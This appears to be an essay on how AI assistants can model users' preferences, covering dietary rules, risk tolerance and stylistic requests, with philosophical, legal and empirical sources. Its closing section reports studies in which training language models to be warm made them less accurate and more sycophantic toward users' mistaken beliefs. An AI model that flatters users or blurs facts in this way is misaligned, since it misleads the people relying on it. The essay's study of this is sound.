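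Learned rules also need to work in new situations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that when people with different goals share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that accounts for what all of them do. Suppose the user who limits red meat for their heart allows themselves one meat dinner a week, and that a meat dinner scores 9 and a meatless one 6. If the penalty on meat is below 3, a planner would serve meat every night, and if it is above 3, the planner would never serve it. Only a penalty of exactly 3 makes one meat dinner a week as good as any other plan. If meatless dinners score only 3, the penalty has to be exactly 6.

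A total ban is easier to imitate because any large enough penalty on the forbidden food will work. But a planner can't learn how large the penalty must be from weeks when the permitted food is good. A penalty of 4 fits all the user's choices in those weeks, but it fails to rule out the forbidden dish once the permitted dish's score drops to 3.

Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by learning which behaviour is safe. Their method accepts any blend of the behaviours people have demonstrated. It can learn to keep a proper distance from other cars from drivers turning left and right, then apply this when driving straight on. In their tests, the constraints carried over to new tasks and environments, while methods that learned only a reward often produced unsafe behaviour. The same approach would protect a user who eats halal, because any blend of pork-free dinners is also pork-free. But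 it would be overcautious, and might never suggest a permitted dish unlike anything she had eaten before.

A constraint that applies across different situations can belong to the environment or to a person. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes learning constraints from a simulated four-legged robot and applying them to a robot of another shape and to one with two disabled legs. The experiment was based on the idea that many constraints are part of the environment, as a speed limit applies to every vehicle on a road. A halal rule belongs to a person and goes with her to other kitchens and countries. So does a peanut allergy, so even a perfect record of what a user avoids, and where, might not distinguish the religious rule from the allergy.

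### Four people who avoid prawns

Asking the user is often easier than watching her for longer. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a similar approach for robots, in which the system chooses situations where a demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty about a constraint. An assistant can choose its questions the same way.

Four hypothetical users never eat prawns. One is allergic to shellfish. Another has gout, and a doctor has advised against them. The third objects to how prawns are farmed and killed, and the fourth keeps kosher, the Jewish dietary law that forbids shellfish. The table gives each user's expected answers.

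| Question | Allergy | Gout | Concern for animals | Kosher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you eat prawns if a doctor said they were safe for you? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is a little shrimp paste in the sauce all right? | No | Probably | No | No |
| Would you eat prawn meat grown from cells, with no animal harmed? | No | Only a little | Probably | Only if her rabbi allows it |

The question about the doctor separates the two users with a medical reason from the two with a conviction. Shrimp paste then separates the allergy from the gout, and cell-grown prawn meat separates the concern for animals from the religious rule. Asking "Who could tell you it was all right to eat this?" might distinguish the users nearly as well. The allergic user would name an allergist and the kosher user a rabbi, while the user who cares about animals would probably want to know more about the farm.

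A user can have several reasons for avoiding one food. Someone who keeps kosher may also be allergic to shellfish, and would still refuse prawns if the allergy disappeared. An assistant should store these reasons separately instead of picking the most likely one. It also shouldn't ask for reasons it doesn't need, partly because data-protection law gives special protection to information that reveals a person's religion. For example, it doesn't need to know why someone wants a single recipe without prawns.

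### How British tribunals treated veganism and vegetarianism

British employment tribunals have had to decide which diets express a conviction, because the Equality Act 2010 protects people from discrimination over a religious or philosophical belief. A belief counts as philosophical only if it meets the criteria from *Grainger v Nicholson*. The person must genuinely hold it, and it must be a belief rather than an opinion based on the information available at the time. It must also concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life, be sufficiently cogent, serious, cohesive and important, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society.

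In *Mr G Conisbee v Crossley Farms Ltd and others* (2019), a man who had worked as a waiter and barman claimed he had suffered discrimination because he was vegetarian. Employment Judge Postle accepted that his belief was genuine but held that vegetarianism did not qualify for legal protection. *A critique of the decision in Conisbee* (Cranmer and Sandberg, 2020) quotes the judge as calling vegetarianism "a lifestyle choice". He thought it lacked cohesion because people adopt it for many reasons, including health, concern about how farmers rear animals, and personal taste, whereas vegans largely share the same reasons.

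Four months later, the same judge decided that ethical veganism was a philosophical belief. Jordi Casamitjana, a zoologist, had brought a discrimination claim against the League Against Cruel Sports, an animal-welfare charity. The charity conceded that ethical veganism could be such a belief, but the judge still had to satisfy himself that it was. The Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Mr J Casamitjana Costa v The League Against Cruel Sports* (2020) describes in detail how Casamitjana lived. He avoided figs because a wasp might have died inside them, wrote to manufacturers about unclear labels, and walked to places within an hour of home to avoid taking a bus that might hit insects or birds. The judge concluded that this was a serious and coherent conviction that shaped nearly everything Casamitjana did. The parties later settled, according to the Employment Tribunals' consent judgment in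 *Mr J Casamitjana Costa v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), so the tribunal never ruled on the discrimination claim.

Casamitjana avoided animal products strictly but allowed some exceptions. On journeys to remote places he "would rather go hungry than consume an animal product". But he didn't think it broke his principles to use an essential product that had no alternative, and the judge accepted that he might not always be able to avoid medical procedures that involved animals. The judge also held that ethical veganism was still a belief even if Casamitjana sometimes fell short of it. Similarly, an assistant should be slow to conclude that a user isn't really vegan because of one cheese sandwich.

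Cranmer and Sandberg mainly object to the vegetarian case on the grounds that disagreement among people who share a practice doesn't show that any of them lacks a conviction. They cite the legal scholar Peter Edge, who points out that a Buddhist vegan and an atheist vegan may have different reasons. Marxists and Christians also disagree among themselves. McKeown and Dunn (2021), in *A Life‑Style Choice or a Philosophical Belief*, likewise argue that the tribunal misunderstood vegetarianism, though they don't think the law should protect everyone who follows a meat-free diet.

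The criticism is right, and it also applies to user models. The judge's list of reasons for being vegetarian includes a circumstance (health), a value (concern for animals) and a taste, so knowing that someone is vegetarian isn't enough to know why they avoid meat. But it may still be possible to find out, and in this case the claimant had already given his reason, that people should not breed, cage or kill animals for food.

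The judge in the vegan case also relied on Lord Nicholls's opinion in an earlier case, *Williamson*, which held that courts may ask whether a person sincerely holds a religious belief but may not measure it against the religion's orthodox teaching. If a Muslim user says she eats any chicken but no pork, an assistant should likewise plan for the rule she follows, not a stricter one from a textbook.

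### Who should bear the cost of a conviction

Halal meat often costs more and takes longer to buy where few shops sell it. Most people think society should help with the costs of a disability, but philosophers disagree about whether the costs of a religious conviction are similar.

Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), compares a person who can't drive because of a disability with one whose religion forbids driving. The disability takes away an option, while the believer still has the option but also has a reason not to use it. Barry accepts that people can't change their beliefs, or many of their preferences, at will, but he doesn't think this turns either into a disability. He makes a similar argument about laws that require slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. Some Muslims and Jews can't accept the meat, but nobody has to eat meat, so Barry thinks the law leaves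 them with the same opportunities as everyone else.

Bhikhu Parekh had taken the opposite view in *Rethinking Multiculturalism* (2000), arguing that opportunity depends partly on the person, and that an option is not a real opportunity for someone whose culture leaves them unable to use it. This explains why it would be odd to tell a hungry Muslim that she has the opportunity to eat a pork pie. Taken literally, though, it might also mean that anyone with a strong enough aversion to flying has no opportunity to fly, and few people would want to compensate them for that.

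Peter Jones, in his 1994 article "Bearing the Consequences of Belief", rejects the comparison with disability for a different reason. Someone with a bad leg would like to be rid of it, but a believer thinks her belief is true. Offering to compensate her for holding it would treat her faith as an affliction. Jones also thinks it is unfair for people to shift the burdens of their convictions onto others who don't share them.

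Cohen would help only people who want to be free of their disadvantage, which answers part of this objection. A believer who feels guilty after eating pork doesn't qualify if she thinks she should feel guilty. A believer who pays extra for halal chicken does qualify because, like the lover of Berg's music, she objects only to the expense. Jones could answer that the expense still results from her belief, but it also results from where she lives. In a town with ten halal butchers, she would pay less with the same conviction. The extra cost therefore looks more like bad luck than part of her faith, unlike the effort of fasting.

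Suppose an assistant is ordering lunch for ten colleagues from a fixed budget, and a halal meal costs £4 more than the others. If one colleague needed a peanut-free meal that also cost £4 more, the assistant would normally take the extra from the shared budget. Doing the same for the halal meal would fit Cohen's view. Barry could accept it as a courtesy, but not as something the colleague was entitled to. A designer who handles religious rules exactly like allergies has therefore, perhaps unknowingly, taken a side on who should pay.

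### Applying the five tests

Under the information test, an entry is a value if new facts would not change it, so a halal rule usually counts as one. If a user learns that a sweet contains pork gelatine, she stops buying the sweet but keeps the rule. She would also keep it if she learned that pork is healthy. The result is less clear than for the user who cared about hens, because the halal rule depends on a belief about what God commands. A user who keeps halal would probably drop the rule if she lost that belief, just as the woman with the negative allergy test can go back to eating peanuts.

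Under the endorsement test, the rule against pork is a value for a believer who would be sorry to lose it. It is a circumstance for someone who has left the religion but still feels sick at the thought of pork and wishes he didn't. Both avoid pork, but only the former believer might welcome help with trying a bacon sandwich.

The generality test counts the rule against eating pork as a value because it holds at home, in restaurants and abroad, but the test also counts a nut allergy as a value for the same reason. By Sen's stricter standard, "I must never eat pork" isn't basic, since a believer would give it up to avoid starving. Her commitment to obeying God might be basic, since she thinks obedience requires making an exception in emergencies.

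The choice test classifies the same rule differently for people who keep it for the same reason. It counts halal as a value for an adult convert, but as a circumstance for someone who was raised to keep it and can't imagine doing otherwise. As with Louis and his claret, the difference doesn't affect what a planner should serve.

The reach test classes an item as a value if the person thinks others should share it, so it can treat similar religious dietary rules differently. Many Muslims believe that everyone ought to accept Islam, including its rules about food, so for them halal counts as a value. Jewish law requires only Jews to keep kosher. A Jewish user who has kept separate dishes for meat and milk all her life, and would go hungry before eating prawns, may not object to her neighbours eating them, and the test would then class her rule as a circumstance or a taste.

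## Risk tolerance

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I don't want to take much risk with my savings." If the assistant stores "low risk tolerance", it records what she wants but not why, and she could have any of four reasons.

A user may avoid shares because she needs the money for a deposit on a flat in six months. That is a limit on her risk capacity, which is how large a loss her finances or situation can absorb, and it is a circumstance. She may instead believe that share prices are about to fall, and better evidence might change that belief. Or she may already live comfortably, so that gaining $10,000 would help her less than losing $10,000 would hurt. She may also give bad outcomes more weight than good ones even when she knows the odds and the stakes, and this weighting is her risk attitude.

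An adviser can find out about the deposit and the forecast by asking. It is harder to tell whether the user gets less value from extra money or gives more weight to bad outcomes, because both lead people to refuse bets that would pay off on average.

### Why a poorer person might refuse a good bet

Expected utility is a rule for choosing between options when their outcomes are uncertain. For each option, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

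EU = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

Under the rule, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. If a picnic has a utility of 8 in sunshine and 1 in rain, and the chance of sunshine is 60%, its expected utility is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2. Lunch indoors has a utility of 5, so the picnic is the better option.

An extra $1,000 usually makes more difference to someone who has little, so utility isn't the same as money. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 is then as good as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

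Ruth has $10,000 and Owen has $100,000, and both have logarithmic utility. Someone offers each of them a coin toss that pays $6,000 on heads and costs $5,000 on tails, an average gain of $500.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after heads | $16,000 | $106,000 |
| Wealth after tails | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Expected utility of the toss | 9.099 | 11.516 |
| Utility of refusing | 9.210 | 11.513 |
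| Certain wealth that would be as good as the toss | $8,944 | $100,349 |
| Decision | Refuses | Accepts |

For Ruth, tossing the coin is as bad as going from $10,000 to $8,944. She and Owen have the same utility function and differ only in wealth, so she would accept the bet too if she inherited $90,000. An adviser who saw only the two decisions might mistake this difference in circumstances for a difference in values and call Ruth cautious and Owen bold.

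Some differences of this kind come from what people care about rather than from their wealth. Two people with $10,000 each may value another $6,000 differently because one wants to buy a van and the other has nothing he wants to buy.

### Two diners who agree on everything except risk

People who have the same means and want the same things equally strongly can also disagree about a risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who are each choosing between a popular new restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre old one that does. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and that dinner there would be more than twice as good.

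Suppose both assign a utility of 10 to the new restaurant, 4 to the old one, and 0 to being turned away. The new restaurant has an expected utility of 5 and the old one 4. Nate follows the rule and tries the new restaurant, but Kate books the old one.

Expected utility can't explain the disagreement because it uses only utilities and probabilities, and Nate and Kate agree on both. It doesn't account for how far apart the outcomes are. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with a toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. If these amounts are utilities, both tosses have an expected utility of 4.5, but few people would find them equally attractive.

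The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function, *r*, that represents the person's attitude. An option with two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one, is worth

REU = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)].

The formula starts from the worse outcome, which is the least the person can get, and adds a share of the possible improvement. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of improvement counts as only 25%. With this function, Kate values the new restaurant at 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, less than the 4 she is sure of getting at the old one.

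Kate's choice could also be explained without a risk function, if she values reliability and so gives the old restaurant a higher utility than Nate does. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that a single number can often represent both how much a person likes something and how they feel about the risk. They prefer to keep the two separate, partly because of a third diner, Tate, who doesn't mind risk but dislikes the food at the new restaurant. He and Kate both book the old one, but if the new restaurant started taking reservations, Kate would switch and Tate wouldn't. An assistant that had stored "prefers the old restaurant" for both would then make the wrong booking for Kate.

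### The Allais choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that gives another reason to separate risk attitudes from utilities. People choose between A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Moving from A to B gives up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and so does moving from C to D. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million). Preferring D to C means the opposite. No utilities can satisfy both conditions, however little the person cares about the extra $4 million.

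Buchak's rule allows both preferences. For a bet with more than two outcomes, it starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each successive improvement in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose someone uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² and thinks $5 million is twice as good as $1 million, with utilities of 2 and 1. Bet A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she prefers A. C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02, so she prefers D. The extra 1% chance of getting nothing matters much more to her when the alternative is a certain $1 million.

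Defenders of expected utility can answer that $0 is a worse outcome in bet B than in bet D, because a person who turned down a certain million will regret it. This may well be true of many people, but if a theorist can adjust the outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit, the theory rules out very little. Other defenders regard the Allais choices as mistakes, which would give an assistant a reason to point them out instead of imitating them.

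### Is caution a strategy or something people value?

If risk attitudes are separate from utilities, it is still unclear whether they are values. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes a bet that could lose all her retirement savings. The bet pays off and leaves her with slightly more than safer investments would have. Has she lost anything she values?

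Buchak would say no. She thinks a risk attitude is a strategy for getting what one values, and the client wanted money and got it. Other philosophers think people can care about the chances themselves. On their view, the client wanted her savings to be safe throughout, and for a time they weren't.

Johanna Thoma (2022) asked the same question about medicine in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*. Suppose one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, while another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The risky treatment has the smaller average loss, 1.8 years, but a cautious patient might prefer the certain loss. If her doctor chooses the risky treatment and she loses no years, philosophers disagree about whether the doctor has deprived her of anything.

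The client's anger wouldn't show that she valued safety for its own sake. She might be angry because the adviser acted without her consent or might do it again.

The dispute affects how a designer should classify a risk attitude in a user model. Kate's attitude is not a circumstance, since her situation is the same as Nate's. It is a value if she cares about avoiding risk for its own sake. But if Buchak is right, it is only her way of pursuing what she values, and a system that sorted every entry into circumstances and values would have no place for it. Thoma adds that a person may have both kinds of attitude at once, and that they would be hard to tell apart in practice.

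### Taking risks for someone else

An assistant that books Kate's dinner has to decide whose attitude to use. Thoma distinguishes three views about people who take risks on another person's behalf:

- On the permissive view, they may use any reasonable attitude, including their own.
- On the required view, they must use a particular attitude, whatever they or the other person would prefer. It might be neutral towards risk, for example, or very cautious.
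- On the deferential view, they should use the other person's attitude if they know it or can find it out.

On the deferential view, the assistant should book the old restaurant for Kate. On the permissive view, it may book either one, and if it is required to be neutral, it must book the new one.

Buchak thinks people choosing for someone else should defer to that person's risk attitude if they know it, while Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than for oneself. Thoma argues that whether to defer depends on what risk attitudes are. If people value safety for its own sake, the usual reasons for respecting their values also apply to their risk attitudes, but those reasons are weaker if caution is only a strategy. She gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left-hand lettuce when two look equally good. Someone shopping for him would not wrong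 him by taking the right-hand one.

Thoma acknowledges that a person's attitude to risk may matter more to them than a lettuce habit, because it can be part of their character. But she also points out that a cautious person might be happy for someone bolder to act for them. An assistant can ask Kate which she would prefer, so the philosophical dispute matters most when the assistant has to act before she can answer.

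Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these views to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A proxy represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. This suits an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, because other people will treat its decisions as the user's. Developers set or limit the risk attitude of an off-the-shelf tool, and users can choose from several versions. Investment firms already offer a similar choice between conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

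The tool model arguably has considerable advantages. It lets developers exclude reckless settings, such as a self-driving car that cuts across lanes because its owner does, and it needs only a rough measurement of each user's attitude to risk. In one version, users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. An AI travel agent for people who answer 0 or 1 would get them to the airport six hours before an international flight, while one for people who answer 9 or 10 would allow one hour.

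The airport example shows why one rating isn't enough. A bold traveller who couldn't afford another ticket may have good reason to arrive early, and the 0-to-10 question doesn't cover that.

### Measuring risk attitudes

Researchers often measure risk attitudes with a list of choices between lotteries. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) offered people ten choices between a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying the higher prize. That chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, so the last was between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. Someone interested only in average winnings would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

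About two-thirds of Holt and Laury's participants chose the safe lottery more than four times. Multiplying the prizes by 20 and paying them in cash raised the average number of safe choices from 5.2 to 6.0. With prizes 90 times the original size, the average was 7.2, although only 18 people took part. When the prizes were hypothetical, the average stayed at about five even when they were very large. People seem to underestimate how cautious they would be with real money, which is a problem for any assistant that relies on "what would you do if" questions.

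Most participants made the low-stakes choices first. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury agreed with their critics that this order could bias the results, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Limited wealth cannot explain the caution people showed over the small prizes. Ruth, with her $10,000 and logarithmic utility, would choose the safe lottery only four times, because a few dollars make almost no difference to her wealth. People who chose it more often either had a cautious risk attitude or considered the prizes separately from everything else they owned.

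The list can't show which explanation is right. If Kate values every dollar equally and uses *r*(*p*) = *p*², she would choose the safe lottery six times. So would someone who follows ordinary expected utility and whose utility is the square root of the prize. Kate would do so because she gives less weight to the chance of a better outcome, while the other person would do so because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) argue that such lists are unlikely to provide enough information to separate the two influences accurately.

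Other methods of measuring risk tolerance give different results. Holt and Laury note that people tend to ask a high price for a lottery ticket they own but offer a low price for one they don't. So the same person can appear to like risk as a seller and dislike it as a buyer. According to a later review by Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, even how participants rank by caution can change with the method.

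Wording also affects which risks people will take. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two responses to an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were worded as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% did when the same outcomes were worded as deaths.

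Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks may work better. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general tendencies. But even these answers change over time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Although there were only four possible answers, 41% of people chose a different one the second time. The 2008 financial crisis may have changed some people's minds, but in a smaller study with no crisis in between, a third of participants changed their answer by at least two points on a 0-to-10 scale within six months.

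### What financial advisers have to ask

MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, requires firms that give investment advice to consider capacity and tolerance separately. They must ask about a client's financial situation, including the ability to bear losses, and about the client's investment objectives, including risk tolerance. Their recommendations must fit both. A client who enjoys risk but needs all her savings for next year's tuition fees should not get a portfolio that could lose half its value, and neither should a millionaire who would hate the loss.

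U.S. rules make a similar but less clear distinction. Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019 for brokers who advise ordinary investors, lists a customer's financial situation, need for ready cash and risk tolerance as separate parts of their profile. But the SEC's glossary for investors defines risk tolerance as an investor's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns, which combines capacity with attitude.

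A combined score makes it hard to know what to do when a client's circumstances change. Suppose a retired man who enjoys risk but has little money scores 4 out of 10, and so does a wealthy woman who hates losing money. If each inherits $200,000, the man can afford to take more risk and would probably like to. The woman could already afford more risk, and the inheritance gives her no new reason to want it.

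### How language models use a stated risk tolerance

Bakshi and colleagues tested how much a client's stated risk tolerance affects advice from language models. They gave seven models the profiles of 800 households from the US survey, including age, income, net worth and one answer about risk from 2007. The models recommended what share of each household's financial assets to hold in stocks. The researchers then replaced the 2007 answer with the same person's 2009 answer and left everything else unchanged.

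For people who had changed their answer, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking the same question twice with identical information moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' replies doesn't explain the larger shift.

In another test, the researchers described 100 households with every possible answer from 0 to 10. For clients who answered 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash always recommended holding no stocks, regardless of the client's age, wealth or time horizon. For clients who answered 10, the seven models took age into account, recommending about 85% in stocks for those under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 or over. Age affects capacity because younger people usually have longer to recover from a loss.

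An assistant can reasonably respect a client's refusal to take any risk, but an answer of 0 for risk tolerance doesn't show the reason for it. A 30-year-old with plenty of savings might answer 0 because she would lie awake worrying, or because she wrongly believes that most people who own shares lose everything. She may want the assistant to respect the worry but correct the false belief.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried warning the models that people's answers to the risk question are unreliable. The warning made the advice more stable for most models, but it raised the average recommended stock allocation for clients unwilling to take any risk from 4% to 22%. That might be an improvement for a client who gave the wrong answer by accident, but if she meant her answer, the assistant would be overriding her stated wishes.

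Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test, a client's answer differed by one level from an earlier one, and the assistant asked about the change. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice ended up 1.9 points from what it would have been without the mistake, compared with 33.5 points when the assistant didn't ask. When the client confirmed the change, the models still adjusted their advice. The scripted replies were clearer than many real ones would be, and the question showed only whether the client had changed her mind. An assistant would need to ask a different question, such as "Could you manage if you lost this money?", to find out whether her caution came from her circumstances.

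If a user says nothing about risk, the model's advice may reflect its own tendencies. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama leaned towards caution, while Gemini showed moderate risk tolerance and gave consistent responses. GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. Two users with the same finances and attitude to risk could therefore get different advice from different assistants.

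### Capacity and attitude under the five tests

The five tests classify low risk capacity the same way as low income, and most correctly count it as a circumstance. Their results differ more for risk attitudes. Kate already knows the odds at the new restaurant, so the information test counts her caution as a value. But she might reconsider if someone pointed out that, over a year of weekly dinners, trying the new restaurant each time would give her an average of 5 instead of 4. If she did, the test would count her caution as a circumstance, even though her situation hadn't changed.

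Risk attitudes only partly pass the generality test. In the German survey, people's willingness to take risks in one area of life, such as driving or health, correlated at about 0.5 with their willingness in another. A single underlying trait could account for about 60% of the variation between people. The rest depended on the area, so an assistant shouldn't assume that someone who arrives late at airports will also be willing to take risks with a pension.

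The endorsement test distinguishes between people who make the same cautious choices. A woman who is proud of her prudence would be sorry to lose it, so it counts as a value. A man who panics over small losses because his parents lost their home may wish he didn't. If he does, his caution counts as a circumstance. He might welcome help taking a sensible risk, while she might find the same help intrusive. The choice test would treat them alike if neither had any say in becoming cautious.

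Under the reach test, Kate's caution about restaurants is not a value, because she doesn't think Nate is wrong to be less cautious. She might judge him differently if he were risking their children's school fees.

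## Stylistic taste

Many of the instructions people give an assistant concern how it writes, such as "use short sentences" or "be blunt". These requests can come from a user's circumstances or values as well as from taste, even though a liking for bullet points seems easier to classify than a diet or an attitude to risk. Some also change what the assistant tells the user.

### Where style requests come from

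Some style requests follow from a user's circumstances rather than their values. A user who is still learning English may need common words and short sentences. A blind user may need answers without wide tables, which are hard to follow through a screen reader (software that reads text aloud).

Other requests are only a matter of taste. A user may prefer bullet points to paragraphs, or "colour" to "color", without having or needing a further reason.

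Stylistic requests can also reflect a user's values. A user writing to older relatives in Korean may insist on honorific verb forms because he thinks people owe respect to their elders. Someone who asks for "firefighter" instead of "fireman" may object to job titles that imply only men do the work. A user who asks for no hedging may believe that adults should make their own decisions without constant warnings, and a writer who says "be brutal" about her short story may care more about honesty than comfort.

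The wording of a stylistic request alone doesn't show whether it comes from the user's taste or her circumstances. A user may want British spelling because she is applying for a job in Leeds, or bullet points because dyslexia makes long paragraphs tiring.

Researchers' lists of style features also include some that can change what an answer says. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) lists a consistently formal tone alongside avoiding words such as "might" and "likely". An answer can be made more formal without changing its claims, but removing those words often makes the claims stronger. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personalizing style, includes "terse" and "formal" among its attributes, but also "prescriptive" and "fact-seeking".

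### Holding the content fixed

A designer can test a style request by keeping an answer's claims and level of confidence the same and changing only its form. If the assistant can't meet the request this way, the request is not only about style.

One of the prompts in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) has nearly the same restriction. A language model must rewrite an answer in a different emotional tone without changing its content, length or conclusion.

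Requests for bullet points or British spelling pass the test easily. Requests for plain wording usually pass, since "high blood pressure" can replace "hypertension", but they fail if the assistant simplifies "the drug helped about half the patients" to "the drug works". A writer's request to "be brutal" passes if she wants the same criticism without softening, but fails if she wants a harsher verdict than her story deserves.

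Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. A careful answer might be:

"Paracetamol is usually a safer choice with lisinopril. One or two doses of ibuprofen are unlikely to harm most people, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and occasionally damages the kidneys. If you have kidney disease or take a diuretic, it's safest to ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen."

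The table shows the same answer in three styles.

| Style | Answer | Change in what the reader is told |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | "Paracetamol usually safer. One or two ibuprofen doses unlikely to harm most people, but can raise blood pressure and occasionally damage kidneys. Kidney disease or diuretic: ask a pharmacist first." | None |
| Warm | "I'm sorry about your headache. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice with lisinopril. One or two doses of ibuprofen are unlikely to harm most people, though it can raise blood pressure and occasionally damages the kidneys. If you have kidney disease or take a diuretic, please ask a pharmacist first." | None about the drugs |
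| Without caveats | "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril. Paracetamol works too." | "Unlikely to harm most people" becomes a plain yes, and the warnings disappear |

A reader with kidney disease would know to ask a pharmacist after reading the terse or the warm version, but not after reading the one without caveats. Terse and warm answers can also fail if the assistant takes the style too far. "Probably fine" omits the warning about kidney disease, and "Don't worry, you'll be absolutely fine" adds a promise that wasn't in the careful answer.

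Some caveats contain no information about the question. If the careful answer had also included "I am an AI and cannot give medical advice", deleting that sentence would have removed no information about ibuprofen. A user who asks for no hedging may only be tired of caveats like this one. The assistant can drop them and keep the warning about kidneys, unless the user already knows it, as a nurse might.

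The fixed-content test doesn't separate tastes from values. Honorific verb forms pass it because the letter to the Korean relatives contains the same news with or without them, but the user wants them because of a value. A preference can also fail the test without involving a value. Someone who reads answers on a watch may need them in ten words because the screen is small, even though that would leave out most of the advice about ibuprofen.

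The test also doesn't cover what readers infer from tone. A cheerful message about a worrying scan might contain only true sentences and still leave the patient thinking the result is trivial. A designer could extend the test to cover what a reasonable reader would conclude, but would then have to predict how different readers react.

### Warmth and accuracy in language models

A careful human editor can make an answer warmer without changing its claims. Language models are less reliable at this, especially when developers train them to always write in one style.

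In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instruction to preserve "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content". The rewritten replies were therefore supposed to pass the fixed-content test. The researchers checked a sample of 50, then trained five models on the full set.

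The training changed the models' tone and also made them give wrong answers more often on medical questions (by 8.6 percentage points), common misconceptions (8.4), conspiracy theories (5.4) and general knowledge (4.9). The average increase was 7.43 points, which is smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. It rose to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When users included a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

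*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, gives the example of asking a model whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models respond that the idea is a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. The warmer answer is friendlier, but it doesn't tell the reader that the idea is a hoax.

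To check whether training in general had reduced accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Prompting models to be warm, without training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can separate the effect of warmth from that of the training data only by also training models on the same conversations in their original tone. The team trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the conversations themselves. On common misconceptions,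 Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. On general knowledge, DeepSeek's fell from 49% to 35% with the original replies and to 44% with the warm ones.

The two sets of results are compatible. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, whereas the cold models were GPT-4o and two others with 32 and 70 billion. Smaller models may lose more knowledge during extra training. Cold replies are also short and direct, which may suit factual questions and could have hidden some of the harm the training caused.

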